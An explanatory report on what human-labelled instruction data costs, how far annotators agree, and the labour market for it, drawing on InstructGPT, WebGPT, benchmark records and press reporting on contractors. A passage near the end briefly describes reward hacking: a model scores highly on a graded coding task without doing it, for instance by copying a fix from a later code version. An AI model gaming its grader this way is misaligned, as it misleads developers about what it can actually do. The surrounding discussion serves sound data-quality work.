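# The cost of human-labelled instruction data, disagreement among annotators, and the limits on scaling it

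## What instruction data is and how people produce it

Instruction data is the set of examples and judgements from which a language model learns to do what a user asks. Models need it because pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches them to continue text but gives them no particular tendency to answer. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. A model that does this well has also picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

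In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. Writing assignments often appear in lists on the web, so this was a reasonable prediction of what would come next, but it was useless to someone who wanted a story. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human data, wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, and they note that GPT-3 did better with careful prompting.

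Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is the further training of a pretrained model on instructions paired with good answers. Researchers had already made large collections of such pairs by attaching instructions to older academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The comparison is uneven because InstructGPT had extra training on human preferences, but a model fine-tuned on only about 13,000 human-written examples also did slightly better than both. The academic collections lean towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended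 writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, and people had to write the missing examples for these tasks.

### One prompt, from demonstration to rubric

An annotator is anyone, paid or unpaid, who writes answers or makes judgements for a dataset. A demonstration is an answer that an annotator writes for the model to imitate. For example, given the prompt "Write a two-sentence email declining a wedding invitation," an annotator might write, "Thank you so much for inviting me to your wedding. I'm sorry I can't be there, and I wish you both a wonderful day."

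*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a model to imitate human text word by word does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. The model also learns to copy the poor demonstrations along with the good ones.

A comparison is a person's judgement about which of two or more model answers to the same prompt is best. Suppose the model produces email A, "Thank you for the invitation, and congratulations to you both. Sadly, I can't come," and email B, "I can't make it because of a work trip. Have a great day!" The annotator picks the one they think is better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer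 may still be poor, because the annotator only judges it against the other answers shown.

Even in this small case, two careful people could easily choose differently without a rule to guide them. Email B gives a reason, which some people think courteous, but the model made up the work trip. OpenAI's written instructions to its annotators would count against B, because they list invented context as a fault.

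A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. The difference between two such numbers translates into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 88%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Some projects let annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without human input.

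A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, and using one moves the human work to an earlier point. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. In the most fine-grained form, every criterion is yes-or-no, so a grader decides only whether an answer meets it, not how well. A rubric for the wedding email might give 3 points for clearly declining, 2 for thanking the hosts, 2 for keeping to two sentences and 1 for inventing no excuse. Email A gets all 8 points and email B gets 5. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) expresses the general rule as a weighted sum, in which the reward is the total of each criterion's weight times the answer's score on it.

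Adding up points loses information, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. A three-sentence email that thanks the hosts and a two-sentence email that does not would both get 6, though they fail in different ways. Developers accept this loss because rubrics work for tasks whose answers no program can check. Rubrics also let developers do more training with the same amount of human work. One experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, about 3,000 in all. A language model then did all the grading during training, for about $12.

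### The InstructGPT pipeline

InstructGPT is an old system, but Ouyang and colleagues documented its human data in unusual detail, and later developers built on the same sequence of steps. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the field, even in 2026.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, they wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The third step used no new human labels. The fine-tuned model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO trained the fine-tuned model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first step's model.

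| Step | Human work per prompt | Training prompts | Written by annotators | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | one written answer | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | an order of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | none | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Annotators wrote most of the prompts for the first step because few customers were sending GPT-3 instruction-like prompts yet. The figure of 12,725 overstates how much they wrote, because for some tasks an annotator wrote one instruction with several questions and answers, and the researchers made several training items from it by changing which question the model had to answer and which ones it saw as worked examples. The answers were also short, and half of those to annotators' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer.

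The effect was still large. Judges preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

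A single ranking yields many comparisons. Ranking K answers to a prompt determines which answer is preferred in each of the K(K−1)/2 possible pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Across 33,207 prompts, that makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed.

These pairs are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Three comparisons between neighbours therefore determine all 6 pairs among four answers, and eight determine all 36 among nine. A strict order of nine answers carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, where one bit is one independent yes-or-no answer. That is about half of what 36 unrelated judgements could carry. The pairs also all come from one person reading one prompt, so if that person misread it, the mistake affects every pair.

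When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass. It fitted its training pairs too closely and predicted new ones worse, because the same answer was used in up to K−1 separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, as one item. The prompt is also the safer unit for counting evidence, so the dataset's size is better given as 33,000 than as anything near a million. For most of those prompts, only one contractor ranked the answers. The researchers give cost as the reason, and acknowledge that repeat labels could have shown them where their contractors disagreed.

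### Who the annotators are

Crowdworkers do small tasks on an online platform, often with no contact with the people who will use the results. Volunteers contribute to open datasets without pay. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead hired contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a firm that sells data labelling, and screened them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, graded the replies, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those who passed worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

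By 2026 domain experts had become a large part of this workforce. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. One of these platforms, Mercor, says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Josh Dzieza followed a Mercor worker for The Verge and New York Magazine. In the excerpt Briefly published as *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, hundreds of people on a single project each write a prompt, the ideal answer (a demonstration) and a detailed checklist of what makes it ideal (a rubric). Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it, according to a Chinese version of the story, 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or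 an advertisement, so AI companies pay people in those trades to write one, according to the same article.

Vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit the annotators and act as intermediaries between them and the developer. In a typical purchase of preference data, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor agree on long instructions full of corner cases, and the data then arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The early batches are largely for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. The cost per accepted item is therefore a better measure of spending than the price of a single answer. It is the total spent on writing, review and rejected work, divided by the number of items kept. If 1,000 answers cost $10 each to write and $2 each to review, and the buyer rejects 200, each accepted answer costs $15.

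Many teams avoid the process altogether by using synthetic data, meaning training examples or labels produced by a model instead of a person. Lambert writes that where developers still pay people, much of the work is now writing prompts and doing tasks at the edge of what models can do.

### Measuring agreement

When two annotators label the same items, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also match some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

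κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the annotators agreed as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that.

Suppose two annotators each judge the same 100 pairs of answers and agree on 73, close to the rate Ouyang and colleagues report for their contractors. Each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, both would pick left on a quarter of the pairs and right on another quarter, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is often easier to interpret in terms of disagreements. Chance would produce 50 disagreements and the annotators had 27, which is 54% as many, so kappa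 is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

The correction matters more when one label is rare. If two annotators each flag 10% of answers as harmful, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Raw agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, slightly below that of the pair who agreed on 73%. Percentages from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, and so are kappas based on different definitions of chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label.

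Fleiss' kappa measures agreement in larger groups of annotators. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, explain it as a count of agreeing pairs. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split four to one on an item, only six pairs agree, so this seemingly strong majority scores 0.6 before any correction for chance.

None of these figures shows who was right. Most datasets still end up with a gold label for each item, the single label that their makers treat as correct, which hides any disagreement behind it. Label noise is disagreement caused by mistakes, inattention or unclear instructions, as when an annotator passes a three-sentence wedding email because she overlooked the word "two-sentence". Human label variation is the disagreement that remains when competent annotators have understood the task and done it with care. For example, two annotators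 may read everything properly and still differ over whether a refusal should come with a reason. More checking can reduce label noise, but it isn't obvious how it could remove human label variation.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between paying a second annotator to label prompts already in the dataset and paying for labels on new prompts. OpenAI mostly paid for labels on new prompts. Whether that is a good use of the money depends on what the data costs, how much annotators agree, and what limits a dataset's growth when the developer can afford more data.

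## What data-collection projects report about time and money

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on human data, but many research projects have recorded how long the work took and what they paid for it. Besides paying annotators to write answers, a project has to find and train them, check their work and discard some of it.

### Contractors' hours and researchers' time

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Their contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations, each of which required finding sources and writing an answer, and made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. That comes to roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrations and 3,600 hours of comparisons, not counting training or the researchers' own time.

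Ten minutes is a long time for a task that is supposed to be much easier than writing an answer. The full procedure asked contractors to read each answer's references, rate how trustworthy they were, mark whether each claim was supported, and give several separate ratings before an overall one. For most of the project, contractors had to follow the full procedure in only a tenth of the tasks. Only the overall rating went into training, so the extra time made the choice more careful but added hardly any training data. The researchers tried using some of the other information as an extra training signal, but it did not significantly improve the reward model.

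Of the 56 contractors, the five most active supplied about half the data. If they worked at the average speed, each put in around 500 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. A project like this depends heavily on a few people staying, and the model learns a good deal from their habits. Nakano and colleagues gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours, checked their work by hand and paid by the hour. They also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor to measure agreement.

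The 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues shows how much researchers' time this kind of supervision takes. Annotators in an earlier OpenAI project had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. To avoid this, the researchers first made many comparisons themselves, then hired a few annotators, discussed disagreements with them and wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

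The researchers continued to supervise the annotators after that. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool used to compare annotators, so part of the budget went on measuring them instead of labelling new material. The researchers also built their own labelling website, held office hours, occasionally discussed disagreements on video calls, and fired the weakest performers. They put the total at "thousands of labeler hours" plus significant researcher time. Because of the expense, they could not collect an equivalent amount of good demonstrations for comparison, as they had wanted to.

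### The $60,000 red-teaming collection

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers red-teamed Anthropic's models, meaning they deliberately tried to make them misbehave. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model. The project collected 38,961 conversations, and the researchers put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, which is at least about $1.54 per conversation. This is consistent with the pay of most workers, who came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations.

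The researchers add that engineering and computing raise the total at least tenfold, which makes it at least $600,000, or more than $15 per conversation. Some of that money went on training and running models, and Anthropic could presumably reuse part of the software, so a second collection might have cost less. Even so, the people writing the data received at most about a tenth of what the dataset cost.

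The smaller figure is the one that later work has reused. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compare human data with synthetic data. They divide $60,000 by the number of samples, get $1.30 to $1.55, and use $1.30 as the price of a human-labelled example. They say this covers only annotators' labour and is meant as an estimate of what similar data would cost to commission. It is a rough guide at best, because one red-teaming sample is a whole conversation and may contain several choices. A single WebGPT comparison takes ten minutes, which would cost $2.50 in wages at $15 an hour.

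Paying per task also affected quality. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for a given group, and could produce many "attacks" with little thought by changing the letter and the group. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. About 50 people produced around 80% of the data, so shortcuts by a few workers could affect a noticeable part of it.

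### A formula for cost per accepted item

The variable part of these costs fits in a short formula:

cost per accepted item = w(t + r) / y

Here w is hourly pay, t and r are the hours spent writing and reviewing an item, and y is the share of items the project accepts.

In the first of two examples with invented numbers, a contractor earning $25 an hour writes an answer in 15 minutes, a reviewer on the same pay spends 5 minutes on it, and the project accepts 80% of answers. Each accepted answer costs 25 × (20/60) / 0.8, or about $10.40. In the second, an expert earning $100 an hour needs 2 hours per answer, review takes 30 minutes at the same rate, and the project again accepts 80%. Each accepted answer costs 100 × 2.5 / 0.8, or $312.50. For 10,000 accepted answers, the first project spends about $104,000 and the second about $3.1 million.

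The acceptance rate affects the cost per answer as much as pay does. If it falls from 80% to 60% in the first example, the cost per answer rises by a third, to about $13.90, just as it would if everyone's wages rose by a third.

Real projects supply values for t and r. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well systems retrieve expert-level material, annotators took about 10 minutes per question and validators took 4. The base rate was $7 an hour, so each question cost about $1.63 before any rejections. If reviewers earn more than writers, the formula needs a separate wage for each. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, 16 undergraduates drafted 800 requests for legal advice at $7 an hour, for a total of $560. Two people with master's degrees in law then spent 15 hours each reviewing the drafts at $15 an hour. The review cost $450, about 80% as much as the drafting, although it took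 less than half as many hours.

The formula leaves out fixed costs such as recruiting, writing instructions and building software. A larger dataset lowers the fixed cost per item, but not the labour per item. If everything beyond wages in the red-teaming project was a fixed cost of $540,000, it would add about $14 to each of 39,000 conversations, but only $1.40 with ten times as many. Wages would be $1.54 per conversation in both cases. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, and at WebGPT's pace a million comparisons would take 80 people working full-time for a year.

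### Expert-written data

The best public records of expert work come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing models. Experts who write training data do much the same work, but benchmark makers may check items more strictly because one wrong answer distorts every later test. Their hours per item could therefore be higher than those for training data.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of rejected work. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on about 400 candidate tasks and kept 321, which comes to about 4.7 hours per kept task, including time spent on rejected ones. Two reviewers checked each candidate, first attempting the task without seeing the model answer and then inspecting both files for mistakes.

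Only 225 candidates, about 56%, passed the first round. Annotators repaired another 96, and the project dropped the remaining 80 or so. Repair raised y from 0.56 to 0.80, but it also increased t and r because people had to rewrite the tasks and review them again. The 1,500 hours exclude further checks by the researchers and their data suppliers, including some in which people solved selected tasks in full. At an assumed $100 an hour, the recorded time alone would cost about $470 per task.

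Similarly, about 40% of the items in *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, needed at least one revision, and more than 20 items went through three or more rounds of checking. One of the five people on the team worked only on review.

Rubrics take even longer to write. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports over 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 research questions and 2,593 grading criteria, which is about 28 hours per question, or a little over an hour per criterion. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second sent them back with comments until both were satisfied, and a third independently reviewed the result. The paper does not separate writing time from review time. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells this kind of labour and has an interest in showing how much effort it takes. The "experts" had strong backgrounds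 in science or engineering but were not specialists in the topic of each question, so specialists could well cost more per hour.

Judging answers becomes expensive too when the work requires experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), built for OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations. Each expert needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task went through five human reviews on average. An expert would need about 7 hours to do a task, and comparing finished pieces of work took over an hour, six times as long as a WebGPT comparison. With nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, evaluating one model takes about 2,000 hours if experts judge every comparison separately. The researchers list cost as a limitation and provide an automated grader as a cheaper, less reliable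 substitute.

Hourly pay, w, depends partly on where the annotators live. For *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, 39 lawyers and doctoral candidates spent about three hours on each question, at an estimated labour cost of more than 100 yuan (about $14). *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) also estimates three hours for each task, which involves collecting information from the web and organising it into a document. At its assumed rate of $15 an hour, each task costs $45 before platform fees. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports average pay of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour for ordinary crowdwork, about twice the local average wage.

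Simple checks are far cheaper. For *DreamRealm* (2026), annotators from professional labelling companies judged whether an edited image supported a proposed answer. They checked 500 an hour and discarded any they were unsure about. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41, including platform fees, for three crowdworkers to label the opinions in a piece of text.

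| Project | What one item involved | Human time per item | Labour cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DreamRealm* | checking an answer against an image | 7 seconds | 0.06 yuan |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | three sets of sentiment labels | not given | £0.41, with fees |
| *LexPilot* | drafting and reviewing a legal query | 8 minutes | $1.26 |
| *MRMR* | labelling and validating a question | 14 minutes | $1.63 |
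| *PLawBench* | writing a legal question and answer | 3 hours | over 100 yuan |
| *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | researching and writing a document | 3 hours | $45 (estimate) |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | building and checking a spreadsheet task | 4.7 hours | not given |
| *ResearchRubrics* | writing a question and about 26 criteria | 28 hours | not given |

The longest time, 28 hours, is about 14,000 times the shortest, 7 seconds, so the number of human-labelled examples in a dataset is a very poor guide to what it cost.

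### Volunteers and employees

Some open projects have avoided paying for each item. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and gave about 461,000 quality ratings. If each message took only 15 minutes, the writing alone would have taken about 40,000 hours, so using volunteers saved a great deal in wages.

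The project's organisers had to build a website that split the work into small jobs, such as writing a prompt, replying to one or ranking replies, and to find moderators to deal with spam and abuse. They also had little control over who contributed. A small number of enthusiasts did much of the work. In a survey of contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. English and Spanish made up most of the dataset, while many of the other languages had very little data.

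More than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers for Dolly, an open model, in March and April 2023. *Free Dolly* (Conover et al., 2023) describes a contest with prizes for the most productive contributors. Databricks did not have to recruit writers or hire a vendor, but it was paying its employees' salaries while they wrote. Employees wrote an average of three examples each, which left most of them little chance to improve with practice, and the data reflects the interests of people who work at one software company.

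For many languages, there is no large pool of annotators to hire. For *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) brought together about 3,000 contributors from 119 countries, who produced roughly 204,000 examples in 65 languages. They had to find fluent speakers of each language and keep them interested. In some languages, a handful of people wrote most of the examples, much as happened with WebGPT's paid contractors.

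A more recent approach saves volunteers' time by asking them only to check a model's drafts. In *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) had a model draft 50,000 instructions and answers in Zarma, a West African language. An automatic checker sent 7,098 of them, about 14%, to five volunteer native speakers, or about 1,400 each. Of the 2,535 drafts that the checker had marked as low priority, 78% needed no change, which means much of the work of reviewing them was unnecessary. The researchers report an 88% reduction in cost, but no one read the other 42,902 drafts before they went into the dataset.

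Unpaid work can also be slow. In the sentiment-labelling study, crowdworkers finished each round within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks.

### When crowdworkers submit model-written answers

Since 2023, buyers of crowdsourced writing have had another reason to check it, because workers can paste the task into a chatbot and submit the result. The newest evidence comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a model. This doesn't show what share of answers were affected. Researchers who had noticed the problem may also have been more likely to respond, but some model-written answers surely went unnoticed. Nine of the 155 respondents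 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier studies on the share of workers who use language models. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using one to answer open-ended questions. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used one to produce text. The figures are close, though the first depends on workers' honesty and the second on the researchers' ability to detect model-written text. Neither necessarily applies to closely supervised contractors, such as those who worked on WebGPT.

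This raises r and lowers y in the cost formula. Reviewers must also judge who wrote an answer, not just whether it is good, and fluent model-written text can pass an ordinary quality check. Among the 44 researchers who had seen the problem, the most common clues were a typical AI style and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 28. Only five used detection software, which is still unreliable. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers.

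Suppose, in the $10.40 example, that a third of the answers that would otherwise have passed are model-written, and that reviewers catch all of them by spending 10 minutes on each answer instead of 5. The acceptance rate falls from 80% to about 53%, and the cost per accepted answer rises to about $19.50. In practice, reviewers will miss some model-written answers, and the buyer will pay human prices for synthetic data. Reviewers will also reject some honest work, which lowers the acceptance rate further and leaves people unpaid for answers they wrote themselves.

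Precautions reduce workers' use of models but don't end it, and a determined worker can always retype a model's answer. Of the 31 researchers in the affected group who had taken precautions, about two thirds had warned workers not to use a model, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of conversations with AI assistants, admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master" status, at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. About 6% of these workers were still marked as low quality. GPT-4o also screened every batch, and the first author read what remained. Collection cost about $10,000, including a pilot study, bonuses and the platform's commission. One respondent to the 2026 survey preferred to work with a smaller in-house group and check its answers at random.

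## What prices, wages and buyers say about the market

The projects with published records mostly used students, crowdworkers and small teams of specialists. AI companies draw on a wider labour market, where an hour of an annotator's time can cost $12 or $400.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares hourly rates on the public job boards of platforms that recruit annotators. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles stated a rate. For each kind of work, the table gives the median rate at the lowest-paying and highest-paying platforms.

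| Work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 5 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 7 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 4 |
| Any role listing English | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) | 13 |

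The range in the English row is wide partly because it includes both generalists and specialists. Writers and humanities graduates seem to fall between the extremes. One advertisement for Mercor work offered copywriters at least $45 an hour, and Futurism describes a recent PhD graduate who applied to Mercor for a role paying $55.

Platforms also hire in different countries, but that explains only part of the spread. Among roles open to US residents, Surge AI's median pay for law, medicine and finance combined is $300, and Volga Partners' is $24. Across ten kinds of work, the best-paying platform typically offers US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. For red-teaming, for example, Mercor's median is $50 and AfterQuery's is $150. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to differences in the work, since a "law" role could involve a student checking citations or a litigator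 writing rubrics.

The best individual offers are higher than any of these medians. Bloomberg found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, which researchers have long used for ordinary surveys.

This is the result of several years of rising requirements. The founder of one AI start-up told Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, that middle-school-level data had once been good enough, but developers had since moved through high school and college to expert level. The head of a company building a training tool for dementia carers said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and experienced caregivers. He was trying to cut the costs by using healthcare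 students and professors.

The buyer pays more than the annotator receives. *Mercor*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend and earn more than $85 an hour on average. If the contractors' share is two thirds, an hour that earns a contractor $85 costs the customer about $128.

### What annotators earn

Contractors can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours of work they will get. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times story by Lora Kelley, republished in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $930 per person per week, or 11 hours of work at $85 an hour, the average rate Mercor disclosed. The average may have changed since then, but most of these contractors clearly aren't earning a full-time income at the advertised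 rate.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, his 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. The Chinese translation by 科技迷M describes a worker called Katya, who joined a Mercor project that paused after two days and ended within the week. On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and the whole team rushed to claim some before they ran out. A later project closely resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find prompts that the model would fail on, with no extra time. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, tighter time limits and falling pay.

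Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies such as Mercor have cancelled thousands of contracts at once and restarted the work at much lower rates.

Some of the work is unpaid. Mercor's contractors run a program called Insightful, which times them to the second and records what they do on their computers. One of them, a television writer, switched it off while he read instructions and whenever he passed the time limit, because he had seen slower colleagues disappear from the project. Someone who bills 20 hours a week at $50 an hour and works another 5 unpaid earns $40 per hour worked. If the project stops for two weeks out of every four, their monthly income is $2,000 instead of $4,000.

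Buyers also have reason to care about the hours workers hide, because they make each task look quicker than it is, and a vendor that relies on its records may set the next limit too low. Time pressure also encourages workers to use chatbots. A retail expert in Dzieza's story had her limit per task cut from 8 hours to 5, then to 3.5. She turned off the monitoring and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt that would defeat them, then used another chatbot to make the result sound human. Contractors evaluating ChatGPT have also been dismissed for using AI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media. The project's rules prohibited ChatGPT, Grammarly and even AI detectors.

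Workers put up with these conditions partly because they have few alternatives. The PhD who applied for the $55 role had been living on food stamps and lower-paid work as a cashier and substitute teacher. Futurism also reports that in a study led by labour researcher Tim Newman, about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance.

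The industry has long used much cheaper labour abroad. Goldman recalls that OpenAI was criticised for outsourcing ChatGPT safety work to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour. A lawyer paid $400 an hour costs more than 200 times as much. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, an annotation firm with an office in Nairobi that once worked for both companies, is closing and selling its assets.

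### The price of a graded task

Much of the new money goes to tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that earn high scores. A task is a prompt plus a grader, which may be a program or a language model working from a rubric. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet application or a travel website.

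Barber and Denain, for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell environments. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Complex software-engineering tasks occasionally reach $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

These prices fit the published records of expert work, such as the estimate of about $470 for each *SpreadsheetBench 2* task. At the same assumed $100 an hour, $2,000 would buy 20 hours. Environments cost extra, at about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack. A developer can spread that cost over many tasks, though, since one application may support hundreds.

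Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a customer pays roughly four to five times as much to be the only buyer, so a $500 task would cost $2,000 to $2,500. A vendor can recover its costs from several customers if it sells to all of them, so an exclusive buyer has to cover the lost sales. In return, the buyer gets training data that its competitors don't have.

The interviewees said experts were fairly easy to find. The bottleneck was managing them and checking their work as the number of tasks grew. One founder said this was the only thing stopping the company from selling more. Another interviewee, much like the crowdsourcing researchers, worried about how to motivate contractors and how to know they weren't just using language models.

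Graded tasks, unlike written answers, also need checks against reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. In a coding task based on a real project, for example, the model may find the correct fix in a later version of the code. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

The difficulty has to be right as well. Many training methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

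P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but at a 0.5% success rate the chance is only 27%. A task the model never solves may be too hard, or it may be impossible because its author made a mistake. To find out, a vendor can pay a second expert to attempt it without seeing the answer.

Tasks also have to be replaced as models improve. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Each improvement also makes the replacements harder to write, as Katya found when she had to look for a model's weaknesses for less money.

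### Why graded tasks took over from demonstrations

A demonstration gives a model one answer to imitate, but with a graded task the developer can score as many answers as the model can generate, including better ones than the task's author would have written. Successful answers can then serve as demonstrations. If the grader is sound, the same amount of human work therefore produces more training data.

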